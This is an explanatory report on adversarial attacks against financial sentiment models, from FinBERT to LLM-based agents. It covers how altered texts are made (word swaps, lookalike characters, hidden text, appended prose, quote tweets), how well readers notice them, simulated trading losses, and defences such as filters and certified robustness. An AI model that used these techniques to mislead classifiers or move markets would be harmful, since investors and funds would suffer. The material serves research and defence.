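Jin and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about TextFooler. They had two native English speakers complete each rating task for 100 film reviews altered in an attack on an older recurrent network. The judges' labels for the original and altered reviews agreed 92% of the time. Average grammar ratings were 4.01 out of 5 for the altered reviews and 4.22 for the originals. The judges also rated each altered review as "similar" (1), "ambiguous" (0.5) or "dissimilar" (0) to its original, and the average score was 0.91.

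The question about similarity probably explains much of the disagreement. Two sentences that differ in one or two words have similar wording, even if one says that profit rose and the other that it fell. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, judges rated whether the *changes* preserved the meaning, and TextFooler averaged only 3.28 out of 5. Even a clear question can produce unreliable answers. When Hauser and colleagues ran a trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, so the researchers added an explanation and an example.

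The 92% and the 4% also measure different things. TextFooler changed the review "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". The new version is ungrammatical and means something slightly different, but many readers would still call it negative.

### What 378 readers noticed

A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), supports both sides. It surveyed 378 adults about film and business reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. Participants first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time in mixed order, labelling the sentiment of each and judging whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 to 4.

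| Text | Correct label | Suspected alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

Readers were not significantly less accurate at labeling the sentiment of TextFooler's texts than that of unaltered texts, which fits Jin and colleagues' result. They gave TextFooler's texts mediocre ratings for meaning, which fits Hauser and colleagues' result, and most suspected that the texts had been altered. Readers suspected BAE's and CLARE's texts less often, but identified the original sentiment of those texts only slightly more than half the time.

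Participants picked out 45% of the altered words in the texts they suspected. When they knew how many words had changed, they found 52%. They were more suspicious of texts with more changes, but the number of changes had no clear effect on whether they chose the correct label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues probably reversed one of their findings. They report that readers were less likely to suspect texts in which they saw grammar errors (44.6%) than texts in which they saw none (73.0%). But the questionnaire asked whether the text "respects grammar rules", so "yes" meant that the grammar was good. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, readers were in fact more likely to suspect texts with bad grammar. This would also explain why BERT-Attack appears to have the fewest errors when readers see its texts alone but the most when they see the originals too.

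These results don't show that readers would catch most altered posts in practice, because the participants knew that a program might have changed the text, and half of the texts in the first part were altered. If only one post in 1,000 were altered and readers suspected posts at the same rates, they would suspect about 350 genuine posts for every altered post they suspected.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more limited. *Q-FAKER* (2025) reports that four evaluators found its altered texts natural and close in meaning to the originals, but that is too few people to establish much. Ten volunteers read altered reviews from LBA, the 2026 hard-label attack, and chose the original label about as often as participants in the 2023 survey did.

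None of this evidence comes from financial text. Dyrmishi and colleagues used reviews of at most 50 words and did not test deletions. They note that grammar may matter more in professional writing.

### The financial evidence

Roth and colleagues ran a rare human test on sentences from Financial PhraseBank. Readers judged that 59% of the sentences altered by the researchers' paraphrasing attack kept their original label, compared with 50% for the word-level attack with insertions and deletions. The sentences from both attacks had passed the similarity and contradiction filters. Readers found that the same paraphrasing model kept the label every time before it was trained as an attacker, so careless reading probably explains few of the label changes they reported.

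These figures lower the attacks' estimated success rates. The word-level attack misled the classifier on 91.2% of the sentences, but if only half of those sentences kept their original sentiment, the rate of genuine errors was about 46%. For the paraphrasing attack, the same calculation reduces 88.1% to about 52%. Both estimates are rough because the test was small.

Two of Roth and colleagues' examples show how much the quality varies. One sentence included the words "the tendency is towards more developed packaging". Replacing "tendency" with "trend" and dropping a comma changed the classifier's label from neutral to positive, and a reader would have little reason to object. The other example replaced "decreased to" with "were limited to" in a sentence reporting that net sales had fallen to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million. Readers can still see the fall from the figures, but some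 versions also cut the earlier figure to "EUR 59", which any careful reader would notice.

Xie and colleagues describe their altered tweets as "very likely to fool human sanity checks", but they report no test with human readers. Some of the printed examples read even more oddly than "exercised in" in the BHP tweet. In one, "at moment" became "at playday", and in another, a "Stock Alert Service" became a "Stock preserving Service". Twitter readers may attribute such wording to haste or spam, though the same errors would look much stranger in a company's press release. One of the original tweets already misspells "might" as "migh".

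Liu and colleagues, whose attack appends text to a sentence, call their examples "imperceptible to human evaluators" but report no human test. A language model rated the texts 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness, and their average similarity to the originals was 0.85. Without the step that rewrites the added text as ordinary prose, the scores were 1.3 and 0.25.

These scores show that the rewriting step turns gibberish into fluent text on roughly the right subject, but not that the added text leaves the news unchanged. A fluent extra sentence about rising costs might also score well on both measures. The naturalness score also provides little information about the search for misleading words, since added text found by random search still scored 3.9 after rewriting. Liu and colleagues concede that judging meaning and naturalness remains subjective.

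### Why a quote tweet exposes the change

A quote tweet displays the original post beneath the new one, so in Xie and colleagues' attack, a reader would see both "filled in" and "exercised in". The reader could spot the change by comparing the two posts, even if the new wording didn't seem odd. People usually quote a post to comment on it, so repeating it almost word for word would also seem strange.

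A high similarity score is misleading here because the closer the copy is to the original, the more obvious the copying becomes. The attack can still work if a program collects the tweets and nobody reads them before a trade, but anyone who later investigates the prediction will have both versions. A manipulation attack does not leave both versions in the input, although a reader may find the original elsewhere.

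### What to ask finance readers

A sound test would use people who read financial news for work and give each group a different task, so that one question doesn't influence the answer to another.

One group of readers would see only one version of each text, original or altered, and say whether the news might move the share price up, down or not at all. Malo and colleagues asked the same question when they built PhraseBank, so the answers would show directly whether the alteration had changed the correct label.

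Another group would read a mix of altered and untouched texts and mark anything that seemed odd, without knowing that some had been changed. The tester would then tell them and ask which texts a program had altered. The share of untouched texts that readers wrongly suspect matters as much as the share of altered texts they catch.

A third group would see each pair with the change highlighted and say whether the company, the direction, the amounts and the degree of certainty were all the same. Some pairs should contain an obvious reversal, such as "rose" changed to "fell", to identify inattentive readers. Others should contain a synonym chosen by a financial editor, to show how readers rate a good replacement.

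Readers should see a quote tweet as it would appear on screen, with the quoted tweet underneath. The test also needs enough texts to detect a difference in accuracy. If readers correctly label 90% of unaltered texts and 85% of altered ones, the test needs about 350 of each for the gap to reach two standard errors.

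## Could such attacks change trades and profits?

A changed label costs a fund money only if the altered text gets into the fund's data and moves the sentiment score enough to change an order before other information corrects the mistake. Researchers have simulated large losses, but an attack can fail at any of these steps.

### From a changed label to a loss

Suppose a fund collects 20 headlines about a company in one day, and its classifier labels 12 positive, five neutral and three negative. With the labels coded as 1, 0 and −1, the average is (12 − 3) / 20 = 0.45. If an attacker turns one positive label negative, the average falls to (11 − 4) / 20 = 0.35. A fund that buys whenever the average is above 0.2 would still buy.

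Reversing one of n labels moves the average by 2/n. A fund that trades on each headline as it arrives has n = 1, so the same flip changes its score from 1 to −1, and it sells instead of buying. A fund that averages is at risk mainly when its score is already close to the threshold. If it bought only above 0.4, the single flip would have prevented the purchase. Averaging over seven days as well would reduce the effect from 0.1 to about 0.014, although the flip would then affect the score for a week.

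The fund's software must also treat the text as important and link it to the right company. RavenPack, which sells machine-read news scores, rates each article's relevance to a company from 0 to 100 and advises customers to use only articles rated 90 or more. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) found no price reaction to articles rated below 90.

### How quickly the market corrects a mistake

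RavenPack later improved its software and rescored its old articles, which showed that it had wrongly sent some out as highly relevant. Von Beschwitz and colleagues used these errors to study how the market reacts to a wrong machine label. At first, prices moved about as far as they did after truly relevant articles. They started to revert after about 30 seconds, roughly the time a fast human trader needs to read the news, and most of the movement had disappeared after two minutes. The initial overreaction was statistically significant but the reversal was not, perhaps because there were few such articles. In the 2018 version of the study, von Beschwitz and colleagues call the price distortions small.

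These were accidental errors about relevance, but a wrong sentiment label could plausibly have a similar effect. A fund that trades within seconds would buy at an inflated price and lose money when the price fell back. To profit from the distortion, an attacker would have to trade in the same short period. The two-minute correction matters much less for a fund that trades once a day, whose loss comes from holding the wrong shares afterwards.

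Repeated attacks might also become less effective. Prices reacted more strongly to RavenPack's sentiment scores in industries where the scores had recently been accurate, so traders seem to adjust how much they rely on the scores. If attacks caused many errors, traders would have reason to rely on them less.

### The $10,000 portfolio

Xie and colleagues simulated an investor who starts with $10,000 and uses StockNet's predictions to buy shares, but never to bet on a fall. Each day, the investor divides the money equally among the shares that StockNet predicts will rise, then sells them at the next day's closing price.

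Over about two years, the portfolio fell to 75% of its starting value without an attack and to 43% when JO added quote tweets with one substituted word. The attack therefore cost the investor another $3,200. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* gives lower final values, $7,000 and $3,800, but the same difference.

The strategy lost a quarter of its money without any attack, so few investors would have kept using it. IBM Research says that the victim models came from academics and that traders probably don't use them directly. Each model has only a single simulated path, and the published comparison doesn't include a portfolio under random attack.

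The calculation that Xie and colleagues describe doesn't deduct trading costs. They mention costs only as a reason to exclude days when a share price hardly moved. If the whole portfolio is sold every day and each purchase and sale together cost 0.1%, trading costs would consume about 22% of the portfolio over 250 trading days. Deducting them would lower both final values and could change the gap between them.

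The choice of days also makes the simulation less realistic. A real investor can't know in advance which shares will hardly move tomorrow, so can't avoid trading them. The test data come from seven separate periods and make up only 13% of the dataset, so the simulated investor may have traded on far fewer days than "two years" suggests.

If the simulation, like the attack tests, covered only correct predictions, every flip either removed a winning trade or added a losing one. A real attacker would sometimes flip a wrong prediction, which would help the investor. The attacker would also have to keep posting altered tweets about many companies. Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, told IBM Research that someone could do this with a few hundred fake accounts.

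### One day of altered headlines

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, January 2026) uses a more realistic trading system, which combines a price forecast with the sentiment of news headlines about ten large American companies. The system averages each company's sentiment scores for the day, smooths them over seven days and trades at the next morning's opening price. It can bet on falls as well as rises, and the simulation deducts trading costs. With FinBERT scoring the headlines, a $1 million portfolio gained 19.2% over 14 months, compared with 7.9% when the system used prices alone.

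One manipulation used lookalike characters to stop the system from recognising the company's name, and the other added bad news in text that human readers couldn't see. Neither was a word substitution, so the study shows what might happen after a system misreads the news, but not how easily a substituted word could cause the misreading.

In each run, Rizvani and colleagues altered the headlines about one company on one day, and they repeated this for every company and every day with news. With FinBERT, the lookalike characters lowered the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points and the hidden text by 3.2. The largest fall was 17.7 points, which would leave a gain of only about 1.5%. This fall covers the whole 14 months, although the abstract calls it a fall in annual return.

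The average losses are surprisingly large for one day's news about one company. If that company made up a tenth of the portfolio, its share price would have to move by 37% for one wrong trade to lose 3.7 points. Most of the loss must therefore have come later, because, as Rizvani and colleagues explain, one changed order affects how the system allocates its money from then on. A changed order can also help the fund. Altering Nvidia headlines raised the final return by 4.6 points, even though altering Tesla headlines the day before, on 28 February 2024, caused the largest loss.

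Most of the hidden-text runs (77%) ended with a lower return, but they all covered the same 14 months and started from the same series of trades. If those original trades were lucky, almost any disturbance would tend to lower the return. Making random, harmless changes to the headlines would show how much of the loss came from the attack.

The attacker also had unusual control, because the manipulation changed every headline about the chosen company that day. On 1 August 2024, FinBERT's scores for nine Nvidia headlines averaged 0.50 before the hidden text and −0.89 after it. If the attacker had altered only the first headline, the average would still have been positive, at 0.30. Someone who controls a single publisher would usually have this more limited influence.

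Rizvani and colleagues tested ten language models, including FinBERT, FinGPT, FinLLaMA and general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google. The table gives the hidden-text results for four of them.

| Model | Return without attack | Headlines with reversed sentiment | Average change in return, up or down | Largest fall in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 65.6% | 3.2 points | 17.7 points |
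| FinGPT | 17.0% | 84.0% | 4.1 points | 16.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 43.0% | 2.1 points | 7.6 points |
| o3 | 16.8% | 40.0% | 0.7 points | 2.4 points |

The label-flip rate is evidently a poor predictor of the money lost. GPT-5 and o3 reversed their labels about equally often, but the change in return was three times as large with GPT-5. This difference is hard to explain, especially since o3's scores shifted further on average (0.90, compared with 0.10 for GPT-5). Rizvani and colleagues attribute o3's resistance to its ability to recognise lookalike characters, but that ability wouldn't help against hidden text.

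They also surveyed 27 practitioners, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds. A third said their organisations used, or planned to use, language models to score news sentiment. Of the respondents, 33% considered it very realistic that manipulated or malicious news could mislead such a model and cause a wrong trade, and 56% considered it somewhat realistic. However, the question also covered false news, so the answers are only weak evidence about word-level attacks.

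### Who can put words into the feed?

The investment writer Klement doubts that outsiders could easily mislead a hedge fund this way, because the fund's models usually read real Twitter data or news from official sources. An attacker would have to break into the data feed. This argument is convincing when the news comes from licensed services, and 16 of the 27 practitioners said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare their news. It is weaker for Twitter, where anyone can post, although the fund may filter out unknown accounts.

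Rizvani and colleagues also think manipulation inside a news vendor is unlikely, but they point out that someone could write the misleading text at the source. A company could do this without breaking into anything, because it writes its own press releases and filings, and professional feeds distribute them.

In the 2018 version of their study, von Beschwitz and colleagues also found that news analytics had the greatest market impact for press releases, which are timely and relatively easy for software to interpret. In the 2020 version, they add that the software was particularly good at "seeing through" the releases' positive spin. A company can therefore get its wording into the feed, but favourable wording won't necessarily produce a favourable score.

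### How companies write for machines

Companies seem to choose words with software in mind. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports filed with the American securities regulator rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. They counted a download as automated if it came from a web crawler or from an internet address that had downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day.

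The publication of Loughran and McDonald's word list in 2011 provided a natural experiment. Cao and colleagues found that companies with many automated readers started avoiding the list's negative words after 2011, but not the negative words in an older, general-purpose Harvard dictionary, as would be expected if they were writing for machines. Companies with many and few automated downloads had followed similar trends before 2011 and diverged afterwards.

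For each standard deviation increase in expected automated downloads, the share of listed negative words fell by an additional 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points after 2011. In a 10,000-word filing, that is about ten words, or 5% of the usual number of negative words. "Declined", "restatement" and "restructuring" were among the words that became rarer. Companies may simply have had less bad news to report as they recovered from the financial crisis, but the result held when Cao and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced changes of chief executive.

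Companies that were about to raise money avoided negative words more, while those at high risk of lawsuits avoided them less. This is consistent with companies choosing their words deliberately, given the benefits and legal risks. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the hedge fund Man Group, had coaching to avoid words that algorithms might pick up.

Cao and colleagues repeated the test with BERT, which Google released in 2018. After that, companies whose investors had more AI expertise reduced the share of sentences that BERT classed as negative. This evidence is weaker because the data end in 2019 and the test excludes 2018, which leaves only one year after BERT's release.

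None of this shows that the new wording caused a wrong trade. The filings also differ from adversarial examples because nobody compared each one with a version that had the same meaning and a different label. A company that writes less about its problems may have changed the filing's meaning. Still, Cao and colleagues found that the word list's negative score became worse at predicting share returns after 2011. Companies' careful wording could have weakened the signal, although such signals often weaken once researchers publish them and more investors trade on them.

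Later evidence is mixed. *Execs can game sentiment engines, but can they fool LLMs?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes executives adjusting their language for machines and investors responding by using large language models. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive than other language but didn't appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead used less of it. The study measured how much language was AI-generated, so it didn't test whether managers choose particular words to change a classifier's label.

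### Has it happened in a real market?

No documented market case appears to involve a word-level attack. The best-known incidents involved false news. INSEAD Knowledge notes that after the fake Associated Press tweet in 2013, people disagreed about whether algorithms or human traders had caused most of the fall in share prices. Rizvani and colleagues also cite the Emulex fraud of 2000, in which a forged press release lowered the company's share price.

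A successful word-level attack would be harder to discover, because the news would be true and the altered sentence might look like ordinary writing. In most of Rizvani and colleagues' simulations, the fund still made a profit after the attack, so its owners would have had little reason to look for tampering.

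## What lowers the success rate?

Defences can reduce the success rate of attacks on FinBERT, but they help much less against an attack designed to produce natural-sounding text. Liu and colleagues tested three defences on Financial PhraseBank against TextFooler, GCG and their own attack, which appends text instead of swapping words.

| Defence of FinBERT | TextFooler | GCG | Liu and colleagues' attack |
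|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 75.4% | 92.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 5.2% | 60.5% | 88.0% |
| Trained detector | 4.5% | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| Adversarial training | 2.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% |

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered sentences, with their correct labels, to the training data. Suppose an attack finds that the current model labels "Acme profit eased on subdued demand" as neutral. The defender adds that headline to the training data as negative and trains the model again. The retrained model has new weak points, so the defender repeats the process. The aim is to find the parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training texts, of

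max over allowed x′ of L(θ, x′, y)

In adversarial training, an attack searches for the word changes that most increase the model's loss, and the model is then trained to reduce its loss on the changed texts. The attack finds only some of the damaging texts, so the model may not learn to resist changes that the attack never tries.

Running the attack takes the most compute. TextFooler makes 166 queries per short text, so one round on 2,000 sentences takes about 330,000 runs of the model. FreeLB, one of the defences that Enhos and colleagues tested, avoids the attack's search by shifting the word vectors during training in directions that raise the loss.

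In Liu and colleagues' test, adversarial training cut TextFooler's success rate by 71% and GCG's by 47%, but their own attack's by only 19%. They suggest the training may need to include attacks like theirs. The results don't show whether the retrained FinBERT was less accurate on unaltered sentences, which is the other likely drawback.

Training against one attack can also leave a model just as vulnerable to another. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) gives an example from peer-to-peer lending, using tables of loan data instead of text. It reports AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Training against FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, raised the AUC under that attack from 0.873 to 0.952. Under random "salt-and-pepper" noise, the AUC went from 0.855 to 0.852. The 0.952 is suspicious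 because the retrained model scored only 0.897 on unaltered data. FGSM normally uses the correct label to compute its changes, so the model may have learned to infer the label from them.

Training on altered sentences also risks teaching the classifier wrong labels. Readers judged that only about half of the sentences altered by Roth and colleagues' attack with insertions and deletions kept their original label. At that rate, a defender who adds 1,000 altered sentences to the training data under their old labels adds about 500 errors. Stricter similarity thresholds, like those Hauser and colleagues tried, would remove only some of these errors.

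### Evidence from loan descriptions

The closest evidence from financial text comes from credit scoring. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (Schwab and Kriebel, 2026) studied models that predict defaults on peer-to-peer loans partly from borrowers' written descriptions. Small changes that kept a description's meaning could substantially alter the models' outputs, which can lead to mispriced loans. Adversarial training made the models more robust and reduced mispricing without hurting predictive performance.

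Schwab and Kriebel also tested topic modelling, which represents a description by the subjects it covers instead of its exact words. Replacing a word with a synonym rarely changes those subjects, so it should have little effect on the prediction.

Loan descriptions, however, are not sentiment data. Their correct label depends on whether the borrower repays, so rewording the description afterwards can't change it. Topic modelling would also transfer badly to financial sentiment, because "profit rose" and "profit fell" are about the same topic. The result for adversarial training is more encouraging, but it doesn't show how FinBERT would respond to the same training.

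### Filters

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model rates as too improbable. It can catch "Top unsettled Stocks", but it is unlikely to reject "slide" in place of "drop". Liu and colleagues' attack rewrites its added text as ordinary prose, and the filter lowered the attack's success rate by only 4.5 percentage points.

The filter flagged 72% of TextFooler's texts but lowered TextFooler's success rate by only about a quarter, from 7.0% to 5.2%. If both figures are right, most of the texts the filter caught had not misled FinBERT. The trained detector, a separate model that classifies texts as altered or genuine, flagged 81% of TextFooler's texts but only 12% of those from Liu and colleagues' attack.

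False alarms are the main drawback of filtering, and these results don't include them. Suppose one headline in 1,000 is altered, and a filter catches 72% of altered headlines but also flags 1% of genuine ones. The filter would raise about 14 false alarms for every altered headline it caught. Terse earnings reports and misspelt tweets could easily make the false-alarm rate higher. If the trading system discards flagged text, a company might hide bad news by wording it strangely.

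Some filters try to repair the text. FGWS replaces rare words with more common ones. Enhos and colleagues instead reverse substitutions that have misled the classifier before, then take a majority vote of the classifier's labels for the input text and the repaired versions. Their program reversed only 22.1% of the substitutions in attacked film reviews, but 78.7% of those reversals restored the original word. A tied vote gives the opposite of the classifier's first label. This rule works when the only labels are positive and negative, but a financial classifier with a neutral label would need a different one.

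In Enhos and colleagues' comparison, filters outperformed adversarial training, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' result. Against TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack, two statistical filters left BERT with F1 scores between 82 and 94, compared with 63 to 88 for two forms of adversarial training. But the altered reviews came from attacks on the undefended BERT, so the attacks were not adapted to the defences. The repair method's dictionary of substitutions came from a modified TextFooler, which helps explain why the method did best against TextFooler, with an F1 of 97.4.

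Testers should evaluate a defence with an attack adapted to it. After adversarial training, they should generate new attacks against the retrained model instead of reusing texts that the old one misclassified. With a perplexity filter, the attack should treat the filter's threshold as another constraint and keep searching until a text passes. TextFooler's 2.0% success rate after the defence is weak evidence of safety, because the rate was only 7.0% before it.

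### Agreement among different models

A fund can run several classifiers and act only when they agree. If an attack misleads each of three models on 20% of texts, and their errors are independent, it misleads at least two on 10.4% and all three on 0.8%. If the models fail on the same texts, the attack still misleads all three on 20%.

Different models may fail on different substitutions. Enhos and colleagues found that the most damaging substitutions for a given word differed between BERT and two older kinds of network. But a dictionary of substitutions they built using a model similar to BERT still worked against BERT almost every time. FinBERT and FinGPT share several weaknesses in handling direction words, so requiring them to agree might not help much when "fell" replaces "narrowed". An attacker with access to all the models can also look for a substitution that raises their combined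 loss.

Missed trades could cost more than the extra computing time needed to run three models. If each model labels 90% of ordinary headlines correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right on only 73%. Real errors overlap, which would raise that figure but also weaken the protection against attacks.

### A larger language model

A larger model may use context that a small classifier misses, such as the two figures in "to EUR 145m from EUR 112m". GPT-5 resisted Rizvani and colleagues' hidden text better than FinBERT did, but hidden text is not a word substitution. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a single near-synonym might still change a language model's judgement. Its example replaces "thoughtful" with "polite" in a sentence about an airline's response to delays.

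Using language models many times larger than FinBERT did not by itself protect the financial agents in Liu and colleagues' tests. FinRobot did about as badly with other models as with Qwen3-8B. The attacks cut its accuracy from 77% to 30% with Llama 3.1-8B and from 57% to 19% with Falcon-7B, and each version lost between 60% and 67% of its original accuracy. All of these models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well those would resist the attacks.

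The replacement can also introduce new errors. GPT-6 Luna was less accurate than FinBERT-tone on sentences from analysts' reports, and a generative model is vulnerable to prompt injection. A fund that uses a hosted model also depends on the provider's response time, which matters if the fund trades within seconds.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a proof that no permitted change within the budget alters the label.

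Suppose the correct label's raw score is 0.5 above its nearest rival's. If each of two allowed substitutions can lower this margin by at most 0.2, at least 0.1 remains and the label cannot change. A third substitution could take the margin to −0.1, so the label is no longer guaranteed, although it might still stay the same. The limit of 0.2 must hold however the other words are changed, so testing "plunged" and "slumped" separately would not be enough.

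Interval bound propagation computes limits on how much word substitutions can change a classifier's output. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes how to apply it to text. The method finds a range for each number in a word's vector that covers all the allowed replacements. It then calculates the range of every result in each following layer, up to the final output.

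The ranges can be much wider than the real possibilities. Suppose a word and its two allowed replacements have the vectors (0.2, 0.5), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, −0.6), and the next layer computes 2x − y. The three words give −0.1, 0.8 and 1.2. But the separate ranges for x and y also allow x = 0.6 with y = −0.6, a combination that matches no word and gives 1.8. Later layers can widen the range further. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds became too loose to use on BERT, which has the same basic design as FinBERT.

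Training a model to keep its ranges narrow makes certificates possible. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested small recurrent models on film reviews, allowing any number of words to be replaced, with up to eight substitutes for each. No certificates were possible for normally trained models. One type of model trained for certification was 83.7% accurate on unaltered reviews, and 72.2% of those reviews could be certified. These certificates also covered any number of copies of a neutral text placed before the review. Normally trained models were 85.8% to 90.8% accurate, so training for certification probably reduced accuracy. The models had only two layers and no pretraining.

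### Random masking and deletion

Randomised smoothing is easier to scale because it treats the classifier as a black box. It classifies many randomly damaged copies of a text and returns the most common label. A word changed by the attacker then affects only the copies that keep it.

For a text of n words, suppose each copy keeps s words and masks the rest. If an attacker changes d words, the chance that a copy contains at least one of them is

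Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

No label's share of the vote can change by more than Δ, so the winning label stays the same if its lead over every other label is greater than 2Δ.

For example, if a 20-word sentence has four words kept in each copy, and the shares for negative and neutral are 0.80 and 0.15, the lead is 0.65. Changing one word gives Δ = 0.20, so the label is safe because the lead is greater than 2Δ = 0.40. Changing two words gives Δ = 0.37, and the proof fails because 2Δ = 0.74 is greater than the lead. A 200-word text with 20 words kept and the same lead would be safe against three changes.

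Some methods fill the masked positions with other words to make the copies easier to classify. Wang and colleagues use synonyms, then discard copies whose meaning seems to have changed. But a synonym of the masked word still carries information about it, so a changed word can affect a copy even when it is masked. The simple proof above then needs a further assumption about how the substitutes behave.

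*CERT-ED* (2024) deletes tokens at random instead of masking them, so its certificates also cover insertions and deletions by the attacker. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the tokens in longer texts. This increased the average number of certified changes by more than 50% over earlier masking and deletion methods, while accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

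This defense requires many queries. Huang and colleagues classify 1,000 copies of each input to choose a label and another 4,000 to certify that label. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence. With GPT-6 Luna, choosing one headline's label would take about 11 minutes if the queries ran one after another.

This defense works particularly poorly on short financial sentences. When each copy keeps four of 20 words at random, only 3% of copies contain both "profit" and "fell". The classifier must label the other 97% without at least one of those words, so the winning label is unlikely to have a large lead.

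Published certified rates vary with the texts and the allowed substitutions. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45% on film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews. These figures aren't directly comparable with Xie and Alanwar's 72.2%. None of these studies certified a financial sentiment classifier. Zeng and colleagues see a similar gap across financial AI, where researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks.

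### When robustness hides a change of meaning

A classifier that always outputs "neutral" has an attack success rate of zero because its output never changes. A defender can introduce a milder version of this fault by training a model to keep the same output when a substitution changes the meaning of the news.

The simple verb-and-noun classifier described earlier scores "profit rose" at 2.5 and "profit fell" at −1.5. If the candidate set wrongly lists "fell" as a synonym of "rose", adversarial training adds "profit fell" with a positive label. The model can fit both examples by giving the verb less weight. It then resists the substitution but fails to classify falls in profit as negative.

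Certificates based on masking or deletion have this problem even without a faulty synonym list, because they cover every possible replacement word. If a certificate guarantees a positive label for "Operating profit rose in the third quarter" under any single-word change, the classifier must also label the sentence positive when "fell" replaces "rose", so the certificate guarantees an error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a stand-in for preserving meaning. Interval bounds avoid this problem if the candidate sets exclude words that reverse the meaning.

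The 2022 paper on causal intervention offers some indirect evidence. SAFER, an earlier certification method, made the model somewhat more robust but reduced its accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%. The paper attributes the loss to SAFER's network of substitutes, which linked many unrelated words and made them harder for the model to tell apart.

FinBERT already keeps the same label after most of Cioboata and Bildea's swaps of "profit" and "loss", and a defence that made it less sensitive to wording could make that fault worse. A tester should therefore measure both the rate of label changes after true synonym swaps, which should be low, and the rate after reversals of meaning, which should be high.
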